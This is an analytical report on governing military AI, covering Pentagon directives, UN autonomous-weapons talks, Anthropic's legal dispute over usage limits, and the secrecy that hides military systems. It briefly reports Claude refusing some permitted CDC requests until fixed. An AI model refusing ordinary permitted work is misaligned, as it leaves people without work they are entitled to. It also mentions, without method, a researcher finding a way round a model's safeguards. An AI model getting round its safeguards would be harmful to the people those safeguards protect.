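Lawyers developed these reviews for weapons that stay much the same once built, such as missiles. But a recognition model can behave differently after every retraining, and the treaty does not specify how much change calls for another review. Lawyers also disagree about whether software that only recommends targets counts as a means of warfare. If it doesn't, a state could review a bomb without reviewing the software that recommended its target.

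The law of war sets no maximum error rate either. Whether a commander may rely on a model that is wrong in one case in ten depends on who checks its output, how carefully, and what other information is available. Article 36 does not require states to publish their reviews, and few do. Outsiders can usually judge compliance only after an attack, and only if they can get the evidence.

### Directive 3000.09 and the presidential memoranda

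The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each attack, and does not define "appropriate" by any number or procedure.

Senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon twice, before formal development and before use in the field. They check whether the weapon will work as intended against an enemy who is trying to defeat it, whether operators can understand it, and whether it has passed a legal review. Several kinds of weapon don't need this approval, including semi-autonomous weapons and human-supervised guns that protect ships or bases from sudden attacks. The deputy secretary of defence can waive most of the process for urgent military need.

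The directive is internal department policy, so the department can rewrite it, and the update Trump ordered in June 2026 may remove the 2023 requirements. As written, the power of Hegseth's waiver board also extends to the directive.

President Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 covered much more than weapons, and the framework issued with it restricted how military and intelligence agencies could use AI. The framework prohibited them from removing the human from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, and from relying on AI to estimate civilian casualties without rigorous testing and trained oversight. For other high-impact uses, agencies had to assess risks, test the system and keep an annual inventory, though officials could grant waivers.

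Trump's June 2026 memorandum, NSPM-11, is the current presidential direction on the subject and emphasises getting frontier models to staff quickly. Trump or a later president can replace it by signing a new one. Congress made one of the nuclear safeguards more durable in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, which adopted the policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

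### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. They decide by consensus, so a few states can block a proposal that nearly all the others support.

The convention's review conference, held every five years, met in Geneva in November 2026. A group of government experts had already agreed on "elements for an instrument". Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) urged states to turn these elements into a treaty within a year. On 21 November, states instead gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

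Some delegations at UN talks on a "killer robots" pact would not accept a mandate to "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Most countries wanted a binding agreement, but the United States and Russia opposed one.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement". The International Committee of the Red Cross saw it as a missed opportunity. It wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the rest. After ten years of discussion, agreement to draft something is progress, but the mandate commits no state to any limit. The process will probably not produce a new rule before late 2028.

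States that want a treaty sooner could negotiate one outside the convention. In October 2026, 163 states supported a resolution calling for negotiations in a vote of a General Assembly committee, which can act by majority rather than consensus. States also negotiated the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines outside the convention. The United States, Russia and China never joined that ban, and a treaty on autonomous weapons without them would leave out several of the largest developers. The instrument under discussion in Geneva also might not affect decision-support systems such as Maven or Lavender, because a person still approves the target.

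### Anthropic's two limits

Because there are so few binding rules, a company that wants to restrict how an army uses its model has to rely largely on its contract. Anthropic's attempt is the best documented, because the lawsuits over its dispute with the Pentagon forced both sides to produce emails and sworn statements. The facts below come mainly from Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

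The Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's model for national security customers, in March 2025. By January 2026 Anthropic's terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon knew about both prohibitions when it gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025.

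That autumn, during talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon demanded the right to use it for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. In January Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording in every AI contract. On 24 February he gave Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, three days to accept. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would either declare the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. In her ruling, Lin noted the contradiction in treating the same company as both a threat to the military's systems and essential to them. Amodei refused on 26 February.

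Anthropic based its case on what it knew about the model. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could cause. On surveillance, he argued that existing law was not written to address what AI makes possible. For instance, an agency may be able to legally obtain a person's location records, purchases and social media posts separately, and software can combine them into a detailed profile even if the person is not suspected of anything. Anthropic accepted that the military makes military decisions and, in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), that the Pentagon may choose its contractors.

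The Pentagon's case was about authority. Hegseth told Amodei that his concerns were "understandable" but that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. Under Secretary Emil Michael said that in December Anthropic's leaders had suggested the Pentagon call them in real time if it needed an exception, which would alarm a commander under attack. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation that media reports identified as the capture of Nicolás Maduro. Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

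Outside supporters made the argument more generally. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, argues that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage. This is a good reason to avoid depending on one supplier, but it does not show that Anthropic's two limits were wrong. The Pentagon could have dealt with the risk by buying from someone else.

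The disagreement matters because "lawful" excludes little here. No US statute bans autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09 permits them after review, and the department can amend the directive. A company that accepts "all lawful uses" therefore accepts whatever the department later decides to permit, within the limits of the Constitution, surveillance statutes and the law of war. Supporters of the Pentagon would answer that elected officials should make those decisions. Anthropic thought a developer shouldn't supply a product for a job it believes the product can't do safely.

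### The designation and the lawsuits

On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, and in early March he formally designated it a supply-chain risk under two statutes. The designation allows the Pentagon to keep a supplier's products out of sensitive systems. Anthropic challenged the designation under one statute in a California court. It challenged the designation under the other in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, because Congress had assigned cases under that statute to that court.

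| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Source of the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Broadest verb in the definition | "subvert" | "manipulate" |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, 25 September 2026, by 2–1 |
| Was it retaliation for speech? | Yes | No |

Lin found that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for criticising it, had denied the company a fair hearing and had no legal power to order contractors to boycott Anthropic. The Pentagon's written rationale was a four-page memo dated three days after Hegseth's announcement. Two days after the memo, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, which fits badly with the Pentagon's description of the company as a hostile party. The ruling allowed the Pentagon to end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully.

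The majority in Washington held that the broader statute requires no bad motive. The judges considered Anthropic's training of Claude to refuse some tasks a way of manipulating the product, even if well meant. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that they accepted the California court's reading of the narrower law. The two courts disagreed about retaliation. The Washington majority concluded that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, and pointed out that the Pentagon had kept doing business with the company through years of public advocacy on AI safety.

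Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought "manipulate" should cover only subversive or deceptive acts, like "sabotage" earlier in the same sentence. A National Law Review article by advisers to contractors points out that, under the majority's reading, a software company that can cut off a customer for not paying its bills might also qualify as a supply-chain risk. Other suppliers negotiating with the Pentagon now have to consider that possibility.

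On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can exclude Claude and prohibit contractors from using it in their Pentagon work. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) notes that the ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government.

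### What a supplier can see on a classified network

Anthropic had almost no way of knowing whether the Pentagon kept to the two limits. According to undisputed evidence in the Northern District of California's order, the company hands over a finished model, and the Pentagon or a contractor runs it. Anthropic cannot read the prompts. Software on Claude Gov gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic does not receive the scores, and the software cannot block anything. The company also cannot alter the model or shut it down after delivery.

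The limits therefore depended on the customer's good faith. If an officer had used Claude to help direct an autonomous weapon, Anthropic would have learned of it only if someone told the company or the press. The executive's question about the Maduro operation is consistent with this, since a company with access to the logs would have had less need to ask.

Michael first warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation. The government later moved away from that argument and said its real concern was what the company might build into the next version. A supplier can influence the next version because it decides in training what a model will refuse to do. In 2025, for example, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, until Anthropic helped fix the problem. But the Pentagon and its cloud providers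 test each new model before approving it for use, and the Pentagon can keep running the old one. The D.C. Circuit answered that the military cannot rely on AI "trapped in amber" while the technology advances. That is reasonable, but it applies to every supplier of frontier models, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

Suppliers can do more when the customer uses the supplier's commercial cloud. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to a unit in Israel's defence ministry, after the *Guardian* reported that the military intelligence unit 8200 was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's servers. But Microsoft acted on the newspaper's findings and its own business records, and said it had not looked at the customer's data.

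### The move to other suppliers

Michael told Vincent and other reporters that by 10 September 2026 the Pentagon had moved about 90 per cent of its classified work from Claude to other companies' models, and that it expected to finish that month. He said relying on a single model, whichever company made it, had been a mistake because the leading model changes so often. Having several suppliers also weakens each one's bargaining position, since the Pentagon can replace a company that insists on a limit.

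OpenAI, one of the replacements, nevertheless reports limits much like Anthropic's. In principles published in July, it said its contracts prohibit using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons or for high-stakes automated decisions (quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). It is unclear why the Pentagon would accept these terms after rejecting Anthropic's. OpenAI's may prohibit only what law and Pentagon policy already prohibit, in which case the Pentagon could loosen them by changing its policy. Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater" in an internal memo, but he was writing about a rival that had just won the business. The full contracts are secret, so outsiders cannot compare the wording or tell who decides when a use breaks the terms.

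## Should military AI be governed separately from civilian AI?

The case for governing military AI separately rests on five claims: war has its own law, rivalry between states rewards early use, the harm from errors falls on outsiders, secrecy blocks the usual ways of correcting mistakes, and states will not accept outside rules on defence. Each claim is at least partly true. Together they strongly support different rules for military AI, but only weakly support the broad exclusions in the EU AI Act and similar texts.

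### Sullivan's "abnormal technology" argument

Scott Sullivan, a law professor at the US Military Academy at West Point, set out most of this case in *Military AI as ‘Abnormal’ Technology* (March 2026). Sullivan starts from the work of the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who described AI in 2025 as a "normal technology". They expected it to spread slowly and unevenly, as electricity and the internet did, because organisations avoid risk, regulation causes friction, and fitting new tools into established work is expensive. But they treated military AI as an exception that needed deeper analysis.

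Sullivan tries to explain the exception by pointing to checks on civilian institutions that armies mostly lack. Doctors may be liable if they rely on an AI tool that isn't yet standard practice, so they tend to stick with what they know. Judges notice when a chatbot invents legal citations, and applicants sue when a hiring tool discriminates. An army, by contrast, worries that its enemy will adopt a tool first. If the tool fails, much of the burden falls on taxpayers and on civilians near the fighting, and the army can classify the evidence.

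He concludes that governments can't simply extend civilian tools, such as transparency duties and voluntary ethical commitments, to armed forces. He argues for more governance of military AI, including stronger reviews before deployment and forms of oversight that work under secrecy. He also wants the law of war to shape how engineers design high-stakes systems, as well as how commanders use them.

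### War has its own law

Soldiers may lawfully kill enemy fighters, so it makes no sense to judge a missile's effect on its target under a law written to keep products safe and protect people's rights. The EU gives this reason for leaving military AI to international law.

However, much military AI has little to do with fighting. *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)*, a paper by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law from the negotiations over the Act, asks about soldiers on a peacekeeping or humanitarian mission who use software to identify faces and read emotions. It was unclear whether this counted as a military purpose. The people being scanned would be civilians, and the soldiers would not be attacking anyone.

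The law of war also covers different matters from AI law. It governs whom soldiers may attack and what precautions they must take, but it doesn't require a supplier to document its training data. ECNL described the Act's requirements as very basic, mostly that a system be accurate, robust and secure and work as specified. An army presumably wants all of that from its own software. The main difficulty is who would check compliance, since an inspector from a civilian regulator may not have a security clearance.

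### Rivalry rewards early use

The Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy describes AI adoption as a race in which "speed wins". Sullivan points to a less-noticed instruction in it, which requires officials to review the resources of exercises and experiments that fail to "meaningfully incorporate AI and autonomous capabilities". A unit that waits for better-tested software may therefore lose money, whereas private companies mostly decide for themselves when to adopt a technology.

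An army gains nothing by deploying software early if the software doesn't work. Special operators in Somalia found the first Maven algorithms useless and disconnected them. Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that uncertainty drives the arms race, because policymakers who can't tell how much AI weapons will matter may overestimate them to avoid investing too little, or even seek out conflicts in which to test them. If they are right, shared testing standards could help rivals as well as bystanders, since a government that knows a weapon's limits has less reason to buy it out of fear.

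The evidence that armies adopt AI unusually fast is mixed. Sullivan notes that the Pentagon has deployed frontier tools to millions of staff, but official figures for its chatbot portal average less than one prompt per user per working day. That looks a lot like the slow uptake Narayanan and Kapoor expected. Sullivan's account fits targeting better, where the number of Maven users doubled in about eight months.

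### The costs of error fall on outsiders

Some of these costs are financial. In mid-2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, instead of choosing one supplier. Sullivan reads this as a sign that the Pentagon could afford for some of them to fail, at taxpayers' expense.

Other harms are physical. Brave1, a technology accelerator backed by the Ukrainian government, lets foreign companies test weapons at the front through its Test in Ukraine programme. Its head has advertised that companies don't have to wait months for testing permits. Sullivan writes that if a weapon fails, Ukrainian soldiers and civilians suffer the consequences.

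Armies do suffer from some of their own mistakes, though. A drone that confuses two kinds of truck may destroy one belonging to its own side. The Ukrainians at risk from an untested weapon are also the people it would defend if it worked, so Test in Ukraine is a weaker example than Sullivan suggests.

Civilian agencies can also be careless with other people's lives. The Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to select childcare benefit claims for checks, during a scandal in which it wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. This counts against Sullivan's claim that no government seems eager to let comparable AI distribute civil benefits. A clearer difference between military and civilian uses is the recourse that victims have. The Dutch parents could vote, sue and talk to reporters, and the government resigned over the affair in 2021, while a family in Yemen has no comparable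 influence over a foreign army that bombs the wrong house.

### How more lawful targets can mean more lawful deaths

Sullivan argues that even if targeting software made no mistakes and found only lawful targets, finding more of them would expand the civilian harm that the law permits, because commanders assess proportionality one strike at a time.

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions prohibits attacks expected to cause civilian harm that would be "excessive" compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Customary law binds states outside the treaty, such as the United States and Israel, to much the same rule. Neither version of the rule limits the total civilian harm over the course of a war.

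Suppose an army's analysts find ten enemy command posts a month. The army expects a strike on each to kill two civilians on average, and its commander reasonably judges that this is not excessive. The army strikes all ten and expects to kill 20 civilians. It then buys software that finds 100 equally valuable posts a month. The commander makes the same lawful judgement 100 times, and the expected civilian deaths rise to 200.

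The total is the number of strikes multiplied by the expected deaths per strike. If the number of strikes rises tenfold, the total rises too unless the deaths per strike fall to a tenth of what they were. The result therefore changes with the assumptions:

| What happens each month | Strikes | Expected civilian deaths per strike | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts find ten posts | 10 | 2 | 20 |
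| Software finds 100 equally valuable posts | 100 | 2 | 200 |
| The same, but better data halves the harm of each strike | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| The extra targets are less valuable, and only 40 pass the test | 50 | 2 for the first ten, 0.5 for the rest | 40 |
| The army can strike only ten, and picks the least dangerous | 10 | 0.5 | 5 |

In the fourth case, the software mostly adds junior fighters as targets, and striking them offers less military advantage. The commander can lawfully accept less civilian harm for each one, so many of the strikes would be unlawful. Something like this is likely in practice, because analysts working by hand presumably look for the most important targets first.

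The last case follows from another rule in the same treaty. An attacker who can choose between targets of similar advantage must pick the one least dangerous to civilians. If an army has few bombs or aircraft, a longer target list gives it more safe options and could save lives.

Sullivan is therefore right about what the law permits. The rule allows a commander to accept some additional harm for each extra target and doesn't require adding up the total. Whether more civilians die depends on how many of the targets the army strikes, how valuable they are, and what it would have done otherwise, such as shelling the whole district. Some states, including Britain, weigh the advantage of an attack "as a whole", which may cover several coordinated strikes but not a whole war.

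His real-world example is weaker than his reasoning. He says Israel went from generating 50 targets a year to 100 a day, but those figures don't reliably measure what the software added, and Israel struck only about half of the targets.

An accuracy test would not reveal this problem, because the software in the example is always right. To address it, a rule would have to require commanders to track expected civilian deaths over a whole campaign. Civilian AI law has no equivalent requirement, which is one of the better arguments for writing rules specifically for military AI.

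### Secrecy and sovereignty

Classification keeps evidence away from the judges, reporters and customers who expose faults in civilian AI. Sullivan adds that American courts tend to defer to the executive on national security, and that the state secrets privilege can keep evidence out of a lawsuit. Mistakes would be hard to correct even without these barriers, because people often can't establish afterwards who was in a building. He cites military researchers who traced about half of all civilian harm incidents between 2007 and 2012 to misidentification.

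A government can check a military AI system even when secrecy prevents the public from doing so. Simmons-Edler's group proposes that states agree on how to test AI weapons and then have their own staff run the tests, without disclosing sensitive details. The rules can be public even if the test results are classified. Secrecy is therefore a reason to change who enforces the rules, though outsiders would have to trust that someone is enforcing them.

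The claim that states won't accept outside rules on defence has the most evidence. In March, Sullivan wrote that even modest international efforts to constrain military AI appeared "dead on arrival". The November talks on autonomous weapons mostly support his view, since they committed no state to any limit.

Yet states have accepted such rules before. Sullivan mentions the nuclear non-proliferation regime, and the Chemical Weapons Convention allows international inspectors into military sites. The EU also applies some civilian law to armies. In 2021 its Court of Justice held that EU limits on working time cover some of a soldier's ordinary duties, but not military operations or operational training. An AI law could similarly separate routine work from fighting. States' reluctance explains why the exclusions exist, but it doesn't show that they are a good idea.

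### Different rules or no rules

People often confuse the view that military AI needs different rules with the view that AI law should not cover it.

Most arguments for governing military AI separately support only giving it different rules. Rivalry, harm to outsiders and secrecy all remove civilian safeguards, so they are reasons to add rules. The law of war is a reason to leave attacks to military lawyers, but it doesn't cover software that sorts job applications for an army. The only argument that points towards excluding military AI completely is the practical one that states are unwilling to sign agreements covering it.

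Excluding military AI from civilian rules does less damage if adequate military rules replace them. Simmons-Edler and colleagues find the existing military rules incomplete. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires a new review after a system changes substantially, but does not define how much retraining is substantial. Simmons-Edler and colleagues prefer Britain's 2024 guidance, which is not binding but proposes certification, outside audits and a list of decisions that nobody may delegate to a machine.

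Civil-society groups tried to narrow the EU's exclusion while governments were still negotiating it. In a paper endorsed by seven other groups, ECNL proposed to exclude only operations that armed forces carry out under the EU's common foreign and security policy. It opposed a blanket exemption for national security and wanted governments to justify each exemption as strictly necessary and proportionate. EDRi's *Potential loopholes in the AI Act could allow use of intrusive tech* (2023) reports that Francesca Fanucci of ECNL and Catherine Connolly of the campaign Stop Killer Robots later called for risk assessments of military and security systems before and throughout their use.

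The groups mainly feared that governments would use "national security" to revive practices that the Act bans, such as scanning faces in public in real time. The final Act kept a broad exclusion, although the Act does apply when police use a military system. The groups said less about how a civilian regulator would assess a classified system, and ECNL's amendment would still have excluded most combat uses.

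### Distinct rules to protect civilian research

Simmons-Edler's group wants separate rules for AI weapons for an unusual reason. They think that badly governed military AI will damage civilian AI research.

Some argue that the gap between civilian and military AI is unusually small, so a government may treat any advance as a security matter. If it can't tell which advances are dangerous, it may restrict all of them. It might limit what researchers publish, where they travel and whom they hire. A university laboratory that accepts defence money may also have to follow classification rules, and its students may end up on military projects they didn't choose.

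Their remedy is to regulate a narrow category well, namely systems that depend on machine learning and contribute to decisions about lethal force. They make five recommendations.

- States should ban AI from making nuclear launch decisions, and either ban or tightly limit its use for advice on nuclear strategy.
- A voluntary international body should set testing standards for AI weapons and keep revising them. Governments would test their own weapons, and only members would help write the standards.
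- States should ban "AI generals", meaning systems that give orders to human soldiers.
- Treaties or other international norms should clarify when civilian AI infrastructure becomes a lawful target. A data centre that runs both a public chatbot and a targeting model is an obvious case.
- Universities and companies should disclose their military funding, and keep civilian staff, models and computers separate from military ones.

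The testing standards seem the most useful of these. An engineer can test whether a system reaches a required level of accuracy in unfamiliar terrain, but phrases such as "meaningful human control" and "appropriate levels of human judgment" don't specify what to measure. But a voluntary body cannot stop a state that stays outside it. The proposal to separate models is hard to reconcile with how armies now buy AI, since the model on a classified network is often a copy of the commercial product.

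The prediction about restrictions on people came partly true in June 2026, when the US government barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using two of the company's models. The government was worried about hacking rather than weapons, so well-drafted rules for AI weapons would not have prevented the ban.

### Shared models, police use and spillover

The strongest objection to separation is that civilians and the military use the same products. Google, OpenAI and SpaceX sell models to the public and to the Pentagon. A flaw that lets users get around a model's safeguards may well be in both the civilian and military copies. A civilian rule that requires developers to look for such flaws can therefore protect an army, even if the law exempts military use.

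Tools also move from security agencies to police forces. ECNL's example is Pegasus, spyware that the Israeli company NSO Group nominally sold for national security. Governments also used it for what they called law enforcement, and abused it there too. ECNL concluded that nobody can define a technology in advance as serving only national security. Pegasus breaks into phones and isn't an obvious example of AI, so it is best taken as a precedent. It shows that a supplier's label does little to restrict how customers use a product, and the same would be true of facial recognition software.

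Civilian rules affect defence even when they exempt it. *Second-order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense* (Cheverton, 2025) describes three ways this may happen. Regulation can change what is on the market, for example if a competition authority breaks up a large AI company that also supplies the army. Judges may interpret civilian law in ways that affect armed forces away from the battlefield, for example when deciding who is liable for a faulty system. Regulation can also add costs or security risks. A public register of AI models might exclude a secret targeting tool but list the commercial model it is built on, which would help an enemy looking for weaknesses.

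Privacy and copyright law could also limit the data available to train a military model. If the law bars police from using a type of surveillance software, fewer companies will make it, and the army will pay more for it. Cheverton, who spent 15 years at Britain's defence ministry, advises armed forces to adopt civilian technical standards where they can and to lobby over the rest. She sees particular benefits in aviation, because military and civilian systems may share airspace.

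PrimerAI, which sells AI to defence customers, sponsored the paper, and most of the paper's examples are possibilities rather than documented cases. Cheverton wants civilian rules to interfere less with defence, while ECNL wants them to apply to more of it. Both consider the boundary between military and civilian AI porous, and their opposing aims make that point more credible.

### The US early-access scheme

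If governments could govern military and civilian AI separately, a security agency could deal with a model's military dangers without deciding who else may use it. The United States tried something close to this in June 2026.

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which created a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government early access to powerful new models. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) explains the steps. Agencies write a classified test of a model's hacking ability. After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency within the Pentagon, uses the test to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The developer may then give government evaluators access for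 up to 30 days before it shares the model with other trusted partners.

Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an earlier draft proposed 90 days. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. Tech Times stresses that companies do not need approval before a launch and that the government cannot veto one.

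*President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a White House fact sheet on the order, lists national security systems, Department of War systems and civilian federal systems together as priorities for cyber defence. This makes sense because these systems run much of the same software, so a model that finds a flaw in one can attack the others.

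On 12 June, before the voluntary scheme was running, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that an Amazon researcher had found a way round Fable's safeguards that might help hackers. Anthropic replied that the same method worked on models that had been available for months.

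Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* quotes the controls as covering "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States". Americans could in theory still use the models, but Anthropic switched them off for everyone, which it said was the only way to be sure of complying. Two weeks later the government allowed a list of trusted companies and agencies to use Mythos 5, and both models returned fully on 1 July. According to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that, under government pressure, it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted.

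Critics disagree about what was wrong with this. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepts that governments should be able to block dangerous models, but calls this way of doing it arbitrary. Officials acted after a release, without a formal test or an agreed threshold, and against a company the administration was already in dispute with. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico that the system was "almost vibes-based", according to PYMNTS. Just Security argues that a compulsory permit system would need statutory authority, which the order doesn't claim.

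CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the administration had finalised the framework in August but had not published it. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner's (2026) *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* listed what outsiders could not find out, including which models the framework covers and who may read it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. Outsiders cannot check the text, so this is an inference from how officials behaved in June, but it is a reasonable one because a developer now knows what may happen if it releases a model against the government's wishes.

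Under the scheme, separation seems to work in one direction only. Civilian AI rules don't apply to the Pentagon, but a Pentagon agency can help decide which civilian models count as dangerous, using a secret threshold. No civilian regulator has a similar power to examine the models on the Pentagon's classified networks. The scheme has also spread a problem of military AI to the civilian market, because the public can't see the standard officials use to judge a commercial product.

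Hacking ability may be a special case. Defenders and attackers use the same skill to find flaws, so any control on it affects both. A model that recognises tanks is easier to govern separately because few civilians want such a model. The American experience may also not apply in Europe, where the EU's civilian AI Office supervises general-purpose models under a published law.

### What people in nine countries think

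The public doesn't seem to treat military AI as an entirely separate subject. Jungherr and colleagues surveyed 1,000 internet users in each of China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1, "not at all appropriate", to 7, "completely appropriate". Three uses were lethal and three were not, and each set ranged from AI giving advice to AI acting alone.

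The table shows average ratings in five of the countries. The last column gives agreement, also out of 7, with the statement that machines should never make decisions about life and death without human control.

| Country | Analyse satellite images | Identify air strike targets | Destroy enemy units without human intervention | Machines should never decide alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 5.40 | 5.38 | 5.06 | 5.71 |
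| United States | 5.22 | 4.85 | 4.31 | 6.05 |
| Finland | 5.04 | 4.93 | 4.22 | 6.12 |
| Germany | 5.33 | 4.92 | 4.15 | 6.17 |
| Britain | 5.08 | 4.67 | 3.89 | 6.13 |

Support for the fully autonomous system was lowest everywhere, but it fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in Britain. These ratings seem inconsistent with the answers in the last column. Germans agreed strongly that machines should never decide alone, but rated a machine that does so as slightly more appropriate than not. The wording may explain some of this, because the question described a defence system that destroys enemy units on a battlefield. An attack on a city would probably have scored lower. Many people also declined to judge, including a quarter of Germans and a third of the French on this question.

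The researchers then looked for attitudes that predicted support across all six uses. The strongest predictor was the belief that AI benefits society, with each extra point on that scale associated with 0.45 points more support for military AI. An extra point of willingness to use military force was associated with 0.17 points more support. Principled opposition to lethal machines made almost no difference to overall support, although it predicted lower support for the autonomous system. Only about 5 per cent of the variation in support was between countries, so support could differ far more between two Germans than between the average German and the average American.

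People who saw more risk in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use, which the researchers had not expected. These people may think their own army needs a technology that dangerous, or they may regard AI as important, for good and ill. A survey taken at one time can't show which explanation is right, or whether opinions about civilian AI cause opinions about military AI.

The survey results give some support to Cheverton's view that civilian and military AI affect each other, because a scandal over a civilian chatbot might also reduce support for military uses. The survey did not ask who should make the rules, so the results don't show that people want one law for both. The survey also left out Ukraine, Russia and Israel, where people have seen the most of these weapons.

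## What does secrecy hide from outside analysts, and what can they still find out?

Outside analysts can often establish that a military AI system exists and roughly what it is for. They have much more difficulty learning how often it errs, how units use it from day to day, or whether it contributed to a particular death. Secrecy causes much of this difficulty, but some comes from the software itself, because even its users often can't explain its output.

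### The double black box

Engineers call a system a black box when they can see its inputs and outputs but not how one produced the other. An image model labels a vehicle as a rocket launcher by combining millions of numbers, few of which have an obvious meaning. Engineers can train a simpler model to imitate the original and study the imitation instead. But the imitation is only an approximation, as Marijan (2025) points out in *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper for the Canadian think tank CIGI.

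Classification is the second black box in what Ashley Deeks calls the "double black box." In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, Deeks describes national security decisions as among the most consequential a government makes and often the least transparent. Congress relies on the executive branch for information. Courts have to wait for someone to bring a case, according to Handrinos's *Accountability Within the Double Black Box* (2026), an account of a lecture by Deeks.

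Secrecy makes an opaque model harder to understand, because people learn how such models behave mostly by testing them. Thousands of outsiders probe a public chatbot and publish its failures, and other researchers build on their findings. Only people with clearances can test a model on a classified network, and they can't publish the results. In *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, a review of Deeks's book, Patel (2025) notes that military lawyers may also struggle to trace what data a model learned from, particularly if a contractor trained it.

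Opacity, in turn, limits what the few people who get past the secrecy can learn. Suppose an army bombs the wrong house. If a human analyst chose the target, an inspector with a clearance can read the analyst's memo and question the analyst. If software proposed it, the file may contain only a score of 0.87, with no reasons for an inspector to examine or a whistleblower to leak. Patel adds that members of Congress may not know why an AI weapon failed, or whether AI helped to write an intelligence report, and so may not know which incidents to investigate.

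Deeks thinks this makes four existing problems worse. In the case of the bombed house, a lawyer would have trouble deciding whether relying on the score was lawful, and a legislator would have trouble judging whether the software was any good. Investigators might not agree on whether to blame the officer, the supplier or whoever labelled the training images. Officials could decline to justify the strike because the facts are classified, and might be unable to explain it even if they wanted to. Deeks argues that secrecy can make even competent people acting in good faith sloppy and prone to groupthink.

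Secrecy and the opacity of the model hide some things better than others. Testers can measure a model's error rate over 10,000 images without understanding how it works, so opacity is a fairly small obstacle to learning how reliable a system is in general. It is a much bigger obstacle to finding out why the system picked one particular house.

### Whether a system exists

A government can hide a system by classifying its existence or funding it under a dull title inside a larger budget. But it still has to pay someone to build the system, and those payments often leave public records.

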